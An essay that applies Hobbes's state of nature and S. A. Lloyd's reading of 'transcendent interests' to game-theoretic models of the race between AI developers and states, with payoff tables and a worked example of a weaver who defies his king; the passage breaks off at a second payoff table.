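# Ideological conviction as a cause of conflict in the AI race: Hobbes's "transcendent interests" and payoff-based models

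## The state of nature, payoffs and the AI race

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to build more capable artificial intelligence first, in which greater speed may reduce safety. Researchers often explain it with an argument that goes back to the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), in which people who would all do better under restraint still end up in conflict because nobody can enforce it. On the usual reading, Hobbes's people act out of calculated self-interest, and models of the AI race treat companies and states in much the same way. But Hobbes may have thought that something other than self-interest was the main danger, and the people building AI may want more than profit or safety for themselves.

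### Hobbes on life without a common authority

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war in England. In the book's last chapter, *A Review, and Conclusion*, he describes the work as "occasioned by the disorders of the present time" and mourns his friend Sidney Godolphin, who was killed in the war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Hobbes wanted principles for building a state that would not collapse from within, and concluded that people should submit to a government with undivided and unlimited power. Hobbes thought even an oppressive government was a light burden compared with civil war.

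The argument starts from a *state of nature*, a condition without any recognized authority that can settle disputes and enforce its decisions. Everyone judges for themselves what they need, what others owe them and what counts as an insult, and acts on those judgments as far as they can.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes's explanation of why the state of nature leads to war begins with equality. Others can kill even the strongest person by plotting or joining forces, so nobody can rely on strength for safety. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Everyone also has a "right of nature", the liberty to do whatever they judge necessary to stay alive. Since almost anything might turn out to be necessary, this amounts to a right to everything.

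Hobbes gives three main causes of quarrels. Competition makes people attack for gain. Diffidence, by which he means distrust, makes them attack for safety. Glory makes them attack for reputation, over things as small as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

Distrust is the cause that later writers on arms races and AI have relied on most. Hobbes argues that the most reasonable way to be safe from others is "anticipation", or overpowering them before they can overpower you. Even people with no taste for conquest have to expand, because others enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Those who would happily live within modest bounds would not last long among such people if they only defended themselves. Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, even if no fighting takes place. He compares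 it to foul weather, which is more than a shower or two.

Hobbes argues that it is rational for people in the state of nature to seek peace, and to give up their right to everything if others do the same. Anyone who gave it up alone would only "expose himself to prey", so people need a common power that can make breaking an agreement worse for them than keeping it.

Scholars still disagree about what makes life without such a power so dangerous, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual explanations. People may be shortsighted and pursue immediate gains at the expense of their own long-term good. They may be fully rational but caught in a situation where the best choice for each produces a bad result for all. Or passions such as pride, envy and spite may overrule calmer judgement, in a few people or to some degree in everyone.

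### Payoffs, games and equilibrium

Mathematics can state the picture of rational people in a trap more exactly than the others. Game theory studies *games*, situations in which at least one actor has to anticipate the responses of others to do well. A *payoff*, or utility, is a number that ranks how much an actor prefers an outcome. In the simplest games, only the order of the numbers counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, which carry the same information as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one for each actor, in which no actor can gain by changing only their own.

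Suppose that two AI developers each choose between working fast and working carefully, without knowing the other's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the numbers below to state the case for racing before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of thinking. Developer A's payoff comes first in each pair.

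| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if both had been careful. That outcome is the only Nash equilibrium in the table. Game theorists call any game with this order of payoffs a *prisoner's dilemma*. Talking beforehand does not solve the problem, because neither developer can enforce the other's promise and both have the same reason to break their promises. The developer who holds back alone gets 0 and is in the position Hobbes described as exposing oneself to prey.

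The game's equilibria depend on its payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing is more dangerous than its advocates believe and that winning is worth less, so they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A developer with a careful rival then gains nothing by speeding up, and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains one too, since slowing down alone still brings 0, so the obstacle to mutual caution in this version is the developers' lack of confidence in each other.

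Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, argues that Hobbes had in mind an *assurance game*, in which everyone prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and abandons it only for fear that others will not reciprocate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes the same disagreement about the AI race, which some writers see as a prisoner's dilemma and others as a "trust dilemma".

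The table works the same way whatever reasons the developers have for ranking the outcomes as they do. A prisoner's dilemma does not need selfish players, though people often assume it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner's dilemma between two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and one who wants to feed those of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Whatever the other saint does, each does better for the children she cares about by naming her own city. Both do so, and both sets of children get less than they could have had.

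### From sovereigns to AI developers

The step from individuals to states is Hobbes's own. Kings and other sovereigns have no power above them, so, Hobbes writes, they stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns along their borders and spies among their neighbours. (Hobbes thought this less miserable than war between individuals, because rulers who arm themselves also protect their subjects' work.)

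Philosophers and strategists took the idea up again during the Cold War. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) recounts how John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the classical example of the prisoner's dilemma, and how David Gauthier compared it to the problem of international disarmament. In strategic studies the same idea became the *security dilemma*. A country arms itself to be safe, but its neighbours cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so they arm too.

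Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, trace models of AI back to that Cold War work. In an early and influential model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) examined how much safety rival teams would give up to build powerful AI first, and how this depends on the teams' ability, information and hostility to one another. In Abraham and colleagues' own model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The countries are more likely to hurry if the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, and they can get stuck at the faster pace even though both would gain by slowing down together. Other models use companies instead of countries. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, two firms choose at every moment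 how fast to develop.

These are all *payoff-based models*, in which the actors' payoffs are fixed and their actions follow from those payoffs and the rules of the game.

The AI race resembles a state of nature closely enough to explain why the approach caught on. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to hold either back. That is fairly close to a condition without a common authority, at least where AI is concerned, though the companies are still subject to ordinary law. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry gives companies and countries an incentive to cut corners on safety,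 and that companies are already doing it. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the race, which he says might not have escalated had they pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. His complaint fits Hobbes's view that promises do not hold without a power to enforce them.

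In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for *pacing*, which means advancing AI capabilities only as fast as safety work can keep up. The same month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI, a rival, over how fast the race could safely go. A developer with the payoffs in the table might well keep racing while asking someone to slow everybody down, itself included, because it prefers 3 to 2 and cannot get to 3 alone. But a developer who truly put preventing a catastrophe above winning might make the same request, so we cannot tell from public appeals for a slowdown which kind of developer is making them.

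### What it would mean for the reasoning to fail

Does this reasoning fail if the actors care about something more than their own survival or profit? Roughly half of *Leviathan* is about religion, which is a lot of pages for an author interested only in self-preservation. The philosopher S. A. Lloyd reads Hobbes as tracing civil war to *transcendent interests*, Lloyd's term for interests for which people are willing to sacrifice their lives. Three kinds of belief about AI might play a similar part:

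- *Accelerationist conviction* is the belief that faster AI progress is a moral good or duty, for some people even if AI replaces humans.
- *Safety-driven conviction* is the belief that preventing an AI catastrophe outranks profit, position or winning.
- *Civilizational conviction* is the belief that one's own nation or way of life must lead in AI because a rival's victory would be intolerable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described the race to AGI in clearly civilizational terms in 2024, saying that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

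People who say such convictions defeat payoff-based models can mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim may not support another.

The boldest claim is that no payoffs could represent these convictions. Payoffs require a ranking of outcomes, so an actor who cannot or will not rank outcomes has no payoffs. A committed person may reject the question of how much extra risk of catastrophe they would accept for a year's lead over a rival. It is hard to say whether such a person has no ranking or just a very lopsided one. The example of the saints does show that an actor can be unselfish and still have payoffs.

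A payoff-based model fails at prediction when convictions could go into the payoffs but the modeller has left them out or guessed them wrongly. For example, a model that equates a company's payoff with its profit will mispredict a company that gives up profit for a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises analysts in this position to conclude that they have misdescribed the players' payoffs, options or information. This advice is sensible but risky, because a modeller who may adjust the payoffs after every surprise can never be proved wrong. The entry therefore asks for payoffs that rest on sound evidence. For AI developers, that would have to mean evidence other than the choices the model is meant to explain.

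A model can also forecast the behaviour correctly and still recommend the wrong remedy. Suppose, for this example only, that the numbers in the table are billions of dollars and that a regulator fines any developer who goes fast $3 billion. Going fast now brings 1 if the rival is careful and −1 if the rival is fast, while being careful brings 3 and 0. Being careful is now better in both cases, so the race stops.

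The payoffs change if each developer believes that a rival's victory would be a disaster for civilization. Being careful while the rival goes fast then counts as −100 instead of 0. Without the fine, both still race, because going fast beats being careful whatever the rival does. With the fine, a developer who expects a fast rival compares −1 for going fast with −100 for being careful, and keeps racing. To change that developer's mind, the regulator would need a fine above 102 billion or some way to assure each side that the other will hold back. A modeller who assumed these developers were profit-seekers would correctly predict the race but wrongly expect the fine to end it.

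The example expresses the conviction as a number, so a remedy can fail even when the conviction can be quantified. Such convictions do weaken Hobbes's solution, because the fear of death comes first in his list of the passions that incline people to peace, and a government that relies on that fear has less power over subjects who have something they would die for.

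## Lloyd's reading: civil war over what people value above their lives

According to S. A. Lloyd, Hobbes knew that a government cannot rest on the fear of death alone, and he built his political theory around that problem. Lloyd, who trained under John Rawls, first argued this in a Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Interpreting Hobbes's "Leviathan"* (1987), and then at length in *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's "Leviathan"* (1992). She thinks Hobbes set out to explain how people can keep the peace when they disagree deeply about religion and morality, consider those matters more important than any others, and will not tolerate behaviour that offends their values.

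### From force to belief

On the standard view, Hobbes's people care most, or only, about staying alive, so they will obey a ruler who can credibly threaten to kill them. Lloyd told Richard Marshall, in *Decriminalising Hobbes*, that she came to call this "your father's Hobbes". Her crude summary of it is "governmental might plus citizen fright makes social order".

Hobbes did write passages that support the standard view. In *Leviathan*, he explains that people accept limits on their liberty to preserve themselves and live more contentedly, and that a common power holds them to their agreements through fear of punishment. *The Ethical Doctrine of Hobbes* separates two questions in his work: why I ought to be a good citizen, and what can induce me to be one if knowing that I ought to is not enough. For the second, it quotes *De Cive*, an earlier book in which Hobbes writes that people will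 knowingly break the law when they expect "a greater good or less evil" from breaking it than from keeping it. If death is the greatest evil, a government only has to make death the likely result of rebellion to deter it.

But a person who expects damnation for obeying a law and death for breaking it will see death as the lesser evil and, by Hobbes's own reasoning, will break the law. Threats of execution therefore cannot reliably control people who value something above their lives.

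Lloyd argues that Hobbes saw clearly that people value some things above their lives. If he did, he cannot have expected force alone to keep order, and his theory has to address people's beliefs about God, duty and honour, because these beliefs make them willing to die rather than obey. A lasting peace then requires showing people that cooperation serves the things they would die for, as well as their safety and comfort.

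Lloyd's doubts about the standard view began with a footnote in which Rawls remarked that a political system at odds with people's interests can last only if they have illusions about the system or about their own interests. She found it hard to believe that Hobbes had been "so stupid" as to think coercion alone could sustain a political system. That is a good reason to reread him, but a more sensible reading is not necessarily an accurate one, so her case depends on what he wrote.

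Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who used Hobbes to refine the theory of nuclear deterrence, called Lloyd's argument "very plausible". As Lloyd remembers it, Kavka liked to say that her reading of Hobbes was probably historically correct, but that his own game-theoretic reading was more interesting because it applied better to current events. She pointed out to Marshall, though, that this was before 9/11.

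### Interests that outrank survival

People with a *transcendent interest*, in Lloyd's sense, are willing to sacrifice their lives for it if necessary, along with their health, wealth and comfort. The obvious examples are religious martyrs and political revolutionaries, who seek salvation, justice or self-determination. Lloyd also includes citizens who volunteer for military service, parents who protect their children, and proud people who protect their reputations. All of them value some ideal so much that they count it among their own interests, hence the title of her book.

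A transcendent interest can be selfish. *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* (2010), a review of Lloyd's two books on Hobbes, lists the kinds of interest she finds in his work. People have narrowly prudential interests in survival and in "commodious living", which requires some property and liberty. They also have moral interests in doing their duty, religious interests in doing what God requires, and a "special prudential" interest in salvation. A person might die for salvation in the hope of a better life, or for justice while perhaps expecting nothing in return. Lloyd's term covers both cases, and the threat of death may fail to deter the person in either.

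In chapter 43 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that it would be madness to obey a command if obeying it really meant damnation. On this account, a believer who rebels for fear of hell is sensible to put heaven above earth and reasons correctly, but is mistaken about what God requires.

Most transcendent interests rarely cause trouble, but Lloyd holds that they lead to disorder when the state or a rival faction frustrates them. Governments even depend on them, since soldiers who valued nothing above their own lives would be hard to keep on a battlefield. A soldier's readiness to die can protect the state or endanger it, depending on what the soldier thinks duty demands.

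Lloyd argues that Hobbes's materialism allows for people who value something above their lives. Older interpreters thought Hobbes's people could pursue only their own preservation, because they took him to mean that human bodies automatically move towards whatever helps their "vital motion", the circulation of the blood, and away from whatever hinders it. But ideas also act on the body, in Lloyd's view. The thought of pursuing justice might quicken vital motion, and the fear of damnation might stop it. A hunger striker refuses food while hungry, and for politics it hardly matters whether the refusal comes from a material brain or from something else.

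### What Hobbes wrote about force and fear

Some of Lloyd's best evidence comes from *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the English civil war, written around 1668. The book is a dialogue between a man who lived through the war and a younger student. One of them asks how anyone could make people obey the law if they have never learned that it is their duty. He expects the answer to be an army, and asks, "But what shall force the army?" He cites the trained bands, England's local militia, and the janissaries, the Ottoman soldiers who had killed their own sultan in his palace.

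This passage helps Lloyd because it lets her reading work even if most people fear death more than anything else, as they may well do. A king can frighten them only through soldiers, jailers and judges, and if preachers convince enough of these that the king is God's enemy, he can no longer carry out his threats. But the passage doesn't fully prove her reading. Soldiers may also change sides for better pay, so Hobbes could have thought that a king needs loyal enforcers without thinking that their loyalty depends on anything they would die for.

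Hobbes had made a similar point in 1651. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he writes that rulers must have their subjects taught the grounds of sovereign power, because neither civil law nor fear of punishment can maintain them. A law against rebellion binds only people who already think they ought to keep faith. People who do not know they have this duty see punishment as "an act of Hostility" rather than justice, and they will try to avoid it with hostile acts of their own when they think they are strong enough.

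Lloyd also points to a story that Hobbes retells in *Leviathan* about a Greek city where young women began hanging themselves. Someone guessed that the women, who evidently despised life, might still care about their honour, and advised the magistrates to display the bodies naked. The suicides stopped. As Lloyd explains it, a romantic idea overrode the women's natural impulse to live, and modesty then overrode that idea.

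Hobbes calls the episode a fit of madness, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary people want. It is better evidence about threats, because the magistrates' threat worked by targeting something the women valued more than their lives. So a ruler may still be able to deter people who have a transcendent interest, if the ruler can threaten that interest. Few kings can do this when the interest is salvation, because a king can hardly threaten his subjects with damnation unless they already believe that he speaks for God.

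Half of *Leviathan* deals with religion, a subject Hobbes gave more space in each new version of his political theory. Chapter 42 alone, where he argues against Cardinal Bellarmine, a defender of the pope's power over kings, takes up more than an eighth of the book. It is hard to see why Hobbes would write so much about religion if he thought the threat of execution was enough to keep order.

Lloyd's explanation begins with chapter 31, the last chapter of Part II. Hobbes says there that subjects owe their sovereign obedience in everything "not repugnant to the laws of God". Subjects therefore can't know whether to obey a particular command without knowing what God's laws require. A preacher who defined those laws could use the exception to excuse any rebellion, so Hobbes has to go on to define them himself. Lloyd suggests that readers start with chapter 31 and finish Parts III and IV before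 returning to the chapters on the state of nature.

Lloyd's reading accounts for the religious half of the book better than the standard view does, but scholars still disagree about what Hobbes meant by that half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some commentators doubt his Christianity was sincere and think he used irony to undermine his readers' faith. Even if Hobbes wanted to weaken religion, he would still have thought it too powerful to ignore.

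Lloyd also has to explain why Hobbes wrote so much about self-preservation if he thought other interests more dangerous. In passages quoted in *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes*, she answers that he was writing about blame. People have a strong natural impulse to defend their lives and may be unable to suppress it, so it would be unreasonable to condemn them for acting on it, or to adopt a morality that regularly required them to die. Hobbes can therefore still think that many people fear dishonour or damnation more than death. On Lloyd's account, the fear of violent death is natural, but the fears that override it come from culture, so different teaching may be able to correct them.

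Lloyd's answer works well for Hobbes's defence of the right to protect oneself, but less well for his passages on how fear of punishment holds agreements together. Rival readings give those passages more weight.

### How preachers made rebels

Hobbes suggested that readers who doubted anyone had ever lived in a state of nature look at how people live once civil war has replaced a peaceful government. He had the English Civil War in mind, and in *Behemoth* he explains who caused it.

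The student asks how a king as strong as Charles I could have faced a rebellion. The older man lists the groups that turned the country against him: Catholics loyal to the pope, Presbyterian ministers, Independents and smaller Protestant sects, gentlemen whose reading had led them to admire the republics of Greece and Rome too much, London and other trading towns, poor people who hoped to profit from a war, and a general public that did not understand what it owed the king.

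Lloyd concentrates on how the religious leaders recruited their followers. Ambitious men taught false ideas about religious duty and what salvation requires so that ordinary people would support a rebellion against the Crown. The leaders may have wanted power, a worldly motive that fits the standard view, but their followers wanted to be saved and did what they took to be their duty. A civil war can therefore start from transcendent interests even if its leaders have none, provided that enough of their followers do. Buying off or frightening the leaders may not end such a war if their followers still believe what they were taught.

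Leaders who raise followers this way may not keep control of them. In Hobbes's account, the gentlemen in Parliament outwitted the Presbyterian ministers, and Oliver Cromwell and the Independents then outwitted the gentlemen, using the army to seize power. Lloyd finds the deeper trouble in what Hobbes calls pride, which is mistaking one's own opinion of right and wrong, or one's own reading of Scripture, for right reason itself and acting on it in defiance of the established authority. People can disagree peacefully as long as they do not insist that their own judgement must prevail, and Hobbes objects to that insistence.

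*Behemoth* does not fit Lloyd's reading perfectly. The merchants and the people who hoped to profit from the war had motives that the standard view easily accounts for. Hobbes also says that few of the common people cared much for either cause, and that most would have fought on either side for pay or plunder. Lloyd can reply that greed alone would not have brought down the king, and that the preachers did the damage that let greedy people profit. But that reply depends on how much each cause mattered, which Hobbes does not judge in his list of groups.

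### Redescription and education

Hobbes insists that threats cannot change a belief someone already holds. He traces people's beliefs to their bodily constitution, experience, upbringing and education, and to how well they reason and notice likenesses and differences. A government can do little about most of these, but it can argue with people and influence what they learn. Lloyd therefore divides Hobbes's remedy into "redescription and reeducation", the first for people who already hold dangerous beliefs and the second for their children.

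*Redescription* means starting from the ideals people already have and arguing that these ideals require peace. Lloyd uses a dispute over abortion to show how this differs from ordinary political argument. One person wants to outlaw abortion because she believes the Bible forbids killing the innocent, and another answers that women need control over reproduction to be equal. This gives the first person no reason she accepts. Someone using Hobbes's method to defend legal abortion would argue from the Bible instead. They might say that it does not forbid every killing of an innocent person, that it does not treat a fetus as a person, that it puts women's equality first when values conflict, or that the relevant passages come from books without authority. An opponent of abortion could use the same method by arguing from equality.

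In Part III of *Leviathan*, Hobbes applies the method to his Christian readers. He reinterprets Scripture to show that it is compatible with obeying the existing sovereign, whatever that sovereign's policies. He grants that God can speak to a person privately in a vision or a voice, but argues that nobody else has a duty to believe it happened or to follow the supposed prophet. This takes away the sect leader's authority without denying anything about God. Hobbes also rejects the Church's authority to interpret Scripture and the idea that the soul is naturally immortal. A preacher who can threaten people with endless torment can always make a worse threat than a king who can only kill them, but the preacher's threat loses some of its force if the soul is not naturally immortal.

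Hobbes justifies reinterpreting the Bible freely by arguing that all truths are consistent with one another, because God made the world and does not make mistakes. If Galileo is right that the earth moves, then a reading of Scripture on which it stands still is wrong. In the same way, if reason shows that people ought to keep the peace, then a reading that commands rebellion must be wrong.

Part IV is there to stop people from slipping back into the doctrines Hobbes has rejected. He asks of these doctrines *cui bono*, or who gains. Some churchmen taught that the kingdom of Christ had already begun on earth, which gave whoever spoke for the church a claim to rule over kings. Hobbes writes that the popes had expected this teaching to give them power over the people, and that the Presbyterians kept it because they expected the same. A doctrine can be true even if someone benefits from it, but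 most people had taken these doctrines on trust, and learning what their teachers stood to gain gives them a reason to withdraw that trust.

Universities are part of Hobbes's remedy because they trained the people who taught everyone else. Children learned their duties from their families and from preachers, who had been taught at university. In *Behemoth*, Hobbes compares the universities to the Trojan horse. In *Leviathan*, he says the sovereign must appoint teachers, examine which doctrines support peace, and ensure that the people know why they should obey. He also recommends *Leviathan* itself as a textbook.

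### A judge whom people accept for different reasons

People who have heard all these arguments will still disagree about many things, so Hobbes wants them to agree on a judge. Lloyd told Marshall that a sovereign is, at its most basic, a person or body that settles disputes on everyone's behalf, so that people no longer act on their own private judgement.

The general argument for accepting such a judge rests on reciprocity, which Hobbes identifies with the Golden Rule. For my own sake, I have to demand that other people submit their disputes with me to a judge, because otherwise each of them will act on their own view of what I owe them. I cannot fairly demand this of them without doing it myself.

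Hobbes also gives different people different arguments for obeying the sovereign. He tells a believer who cares most about salvation that the Bible makes obedience a condition of being saved. He tells a parent who only wants to bring up her children safely that obedience is the best way to keep everyone safe. Each gets what Lloyd calls a *sufficient reason*, one that the person will not see as overridden by any other reason she has. They both obey without having to agree about why.

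This sounds almost liberal, and Lloyd recalls Rawls wondering aloud whether Hobbes had been the first "political liberal". In her 2009 book, however, she writes that Hobbes wanted to move all his readers to "a single comprehensive doctrine" and then use the full power of the state to enforce it. *The Moral & Political Philosophy of Thomas Hobbes* calls that solution "clearly illiberal". The two accounts may describe different generations. Adults with firm beliefs need separate arguments that start from those beliefs, while children taught the official doctrine from the start can all be given the same argument.

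Force returns to the theory here, but in a different role. A ruler cannot threaten a convinced Presbyterian into believing something else, but he can remove a Presbyterian from a pulpit or a university post, and so change what the next generation hears. This half of the remedy needs a ruler who already controls the pulpits and universities. Charles I might have used it early in his reign, but he had little chance once the war had begun. Redescription can start without a ruler's help, since anyone can write a book.

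Lloyd thinks the approach still has uses. She mentions efforts to reform the teaching in some madrassas so that they stop producing jihadists, but does not report how well these have worked. Hobbes wrote for Christians and never attempted a similar reading of the Qur'an, and Lloyd says nobody can know in advance whether a given sacred text will support political obedience. Most people in the AI race share no authoritative text, so anyone who tries redescription with them has to find another starting point.

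### The believer and the king

Suppose a king orders everyone to attend a church service that one of his subjects, a weaver, considers idolatrous. A preacher has taught the weaver that God forbids him to attend and that anyone who obeys the king will lose eternal life.

The king starts by threatening to execute him. The weaver compares thirty more years of life, followed by damnation, with a quick death followed by heaven, and he stays away from the service. A slower and more painful execution would not change his mind, because it would still be short compared with eternity. He also concludes that the king is his enemy, and if enough of his neighbours have heard the same preacher, they may decide to fight.

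Hobbes would answer the weaver from Scripture. He would agree that nobody should obey a command if obeying it leads to damnation. But he would argue that the Bible requires only faith in Christ and obedience to God's laws for salvation, and that those laws include the duty to obey one's sovereign.

The weaver may object that attending the service is a sin. Hobbes replies with the biblical story of Naaman, a Syrian commander who came to worship the God of Israel but still had to bow in an idol's temple beside his king. The prophet Elisha told him to go in peace. Hobbes concludes that when a subject acts only out of obedience and without inward approval, the action "is not his, but his sovereign's" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The weaver can go to the service, keep his own beliefs, and leave the king to answer to God for the order.

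If this persuades him, he still values salvation above his life, and only his belief about how to reach it has changed. The king's threat, which was useless before, now also has an effect, because the weaver no longer believes that defying the king will get him to heaven.

The weaver may be only half persuaded. Suppose he first puts the chance that attending will damn him at 90 percent and the chance that refusing will damn him at 10 percent, and Hobbes's arguments bring the 90 down to 20. (These numbers are illustrative, and Hobbes gives none.) If he puts salvation before everything else, he will still refuse, because attending still seems more likely to damn him. Hobbes therefore has to persuade him that refusing is the greater risk to his soul, not just that God *permits* obedience. This is why it matters so much to Hobbes's argument that obeying the sovereign is a condition of salvation.

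The weaver may also decide that bowing to an idol is a sin whatever he thinks while doing it, and that the permission Naaman received was for Naaman alone. Hobbes would then have to find another passage that the weaver accepts, while the preacher, who also knows the Bible, looks for one that supports the opposite view.

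## Other readings of Hobbes: contempt, uncertainty and rational choice

The weaver suits Lloyd's reading because his quarrel with the king is about his soul. But Hobbes's best-known explanation of war, in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, does not include religious conflict. Lloyd's critics can add that Hobbes treats violent death as one of the worst things that can happen to anyone, and that he thinks subjects can never give up the right to defend their lives.

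### Objections from the text

Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, goes through chapter 13 step by step and finds that Hobbes's argument from equality and distrust assumes very little. Occasional local shortages of necessities are enough, because people who may one day have to fight for food will try to gather supplies and weaken possible rivals beforehand. The argument doesn't require anyone to be vain, cruel or wrong about their own strength.

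In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that fear of death and wounds disposes people to obey a common power. In chapter 28, he says that no one is "bound by Covenant, not to resist violence", even when the violence is a lawful punishment. If people commonly cared more about honour or heaven than about staying alive, it seems odd that Hobbes would make self-defence a right they cannot give up.

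Lloyd can answer with her distinction between what we may blame people for and what they want most. Learned fears of dishonour or damnation often override the natural fear of death, and she told Marshall that hopes of moral or material gain do too. She has support in chapter 38, where Hobbes calls eternal torment "a greater punishment than the death of Nature".

The passage in chapter 11 is weaker evidence for either side. Hobbes goes on to contrast people who fear death with "needy men, and hardy" who are unhappy with their condition, and with anyone ambitious for military command. He evidently did not expect fear to keep everyone peaceful. But he describes these people as poor or ambitious, and doesn't mention ideals here.

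As for chapter 13, Lloyd can borrow a reply from Eggers, who thinks Hobbes's aim there was to persuade the citizens of existing states to obey by making life without a government look as bad as possible. If so, Hobbes had to show there what happens once a government has gone, and could explain why governments fall in *Behemoth* and the religious half of *Leviathan*. This is probably Lloyd's best defence, but it requires her to accept that people who have lost their government can go on fighting without any transcendent interest.

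### Disagreement as an insult

In *Hobbes on the Causes of War* (2011), Arash Abizadeh also rejects the standard view, but he thinks people fight because they feel held in contempt. In his reading, Hobbes's people are fragile, fearful and easily offended. They take disagreement as a sign of contempt, which can make them angry enough to fight over almost nothing. For Abizadeh, as for Lloyd, both the cause of war and its cure are therefore mainly ideological.

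Some of the clearest support for this comes from *De Cive* (*Philosophical Elements of a True Citizen*), where Hobbes writes that failing to approve of what a man says tacitly accuses him of error, and that dissenting from him on very many points amounts to calling him a fool. He adds that no wars are as fierce as those between sects of the same religion and factions of the same state. Hobbes himself attributes this ferocity to the insult, though Lloyd could reply that a small difference in doctrine might still decide who goes to heaven.

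In *The Leviathan*, Hobbes includes "any other sign of undervalue" among the trifles people fight over for glory, whether it touches them directly or through their family, friends, nation, profession or name, so one insult can draw many people into a fight. Bejan (2022), in *Hobbes against hate speech*, argues that insults worried Hobbes well beyond their power to start fights, because he saw that expressions of contempt help to make and unmake social hierarchies.

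To see how the two accounts differ, suppose the weaver's neighbour, a baker, goes to the king's church service every Sunday. One market day the weaver calls him an idolater in front of his customers. The baker hits him, their friends join in, and by evening half the town has taken sides.

Lloyd would start with the weaver's belief that idolatry damns people, perhaps including his own children. The weaver would keep speaking out even if it meant losing his trade or his life. On Abizadeh's account, the baker matters at least as much. He may care little about doctrine, but the weaver has shamed him in public. The weaver may also have felt insulted, because the baker walks past his door to church every week, which implies that the weaver's scruples are foolish.

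If the weaver apologised for the insult but kept his belief, the baker could calm down. But the cause Lloyd cares about would remain, and the weaver would probably confront somebody else soon. If his preacher instead announced that the service was lawful after all, the weaver would have no religious reason to object to it, but the baker would still be angry.

The king's task also differs between the two readings. For Lloyd, he has to change the weaver's mind about what God requires. Abizadeh thinks Hobbes's sovereign exists above all to settle the meaning of the most controversial words, minimize public disagreement, neutralize glory and root out subversive doctrines. This king would decide what "idolatry" means and stop people from arguing about it in the market, but the weaver could privately believe what he liked. The sovereign is also supposed to magnify the fear of death, which would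 do little to restrain a man who is more afraid of hell.

The accounts overlap. Lloyd also blames pride, meaning the insistence that one's own judgement must prevail, and people are probably quickest to see contempt when someone disputes a belief they would die for.

Abizadeh disagrees more sharply with Eggers over how much weight to give glory. Abizadeh (2020), in *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, finds that Hobbes once blamed war mainly on vain people who want to dominate others. By 1651 Hobbes had dropped that argument but kept an older one about how people compare themselves with one another and resent contempt. Eggers also finds that Hobbes's argument changed, but thinks that competition and distrust are the causes that remain in *Leviathan*, and that wounded pride only makes an existing war worse. Eggers is right that these two are enough to cause a war,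 but it doesn't follow that Hobbes thought they caused most wars, and Hobbes lists glory among the three "principal causes of quarrel".

### Can passionate people play games?

According to Eggers, game theory can apply even to people who do not seem calculating, such as martyrs and insulted bakers, because it assumes only that people pursue their desires consistently, whatever those desires are. In this sense, a person full of hatred can be as rational as one who calmly seeks their own good. People stop being rational when they misjudge what they want, how to get it or what situation they are in.

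By that standard, the weaver is a difficult case. He wants salvation above everything and consistently avoids whatever he thinks would keep him from it, but if Hobbes is right about the Bible, the weaver is wrong about how to get it. A more lenient modeller could call him rational as long as his actions fit his beliefs, true or false, and could then predict quite well what he will do. But such a model takes his beliefs as given, so it leaves out how preachers instilled them, which is what Hobbes, on Lloyd's reading, most wants to explain.

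The baker may fit game theory less well. If he would risk his life for his reputation on any day, his punch was consistent with his desires. But if he is appalled the next morning at what he risked over one word, anger made him misjudge what he wanted, and his usual preferences are a poor guide to what he will do when somebody insults him.

Within these limits, Eggers shows how people with very different desires can end up in the same war. Gregory Kavka had distinguished *moderates*, who would be content with modest bounds, from *dominators*, who enjoy conquest for its own sake. The table ranks the outcomes when a moderate meets a dominator, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, with the moderate's number first.

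| | Dominator holds back | Dominator attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate holds back** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Moderate attacks** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

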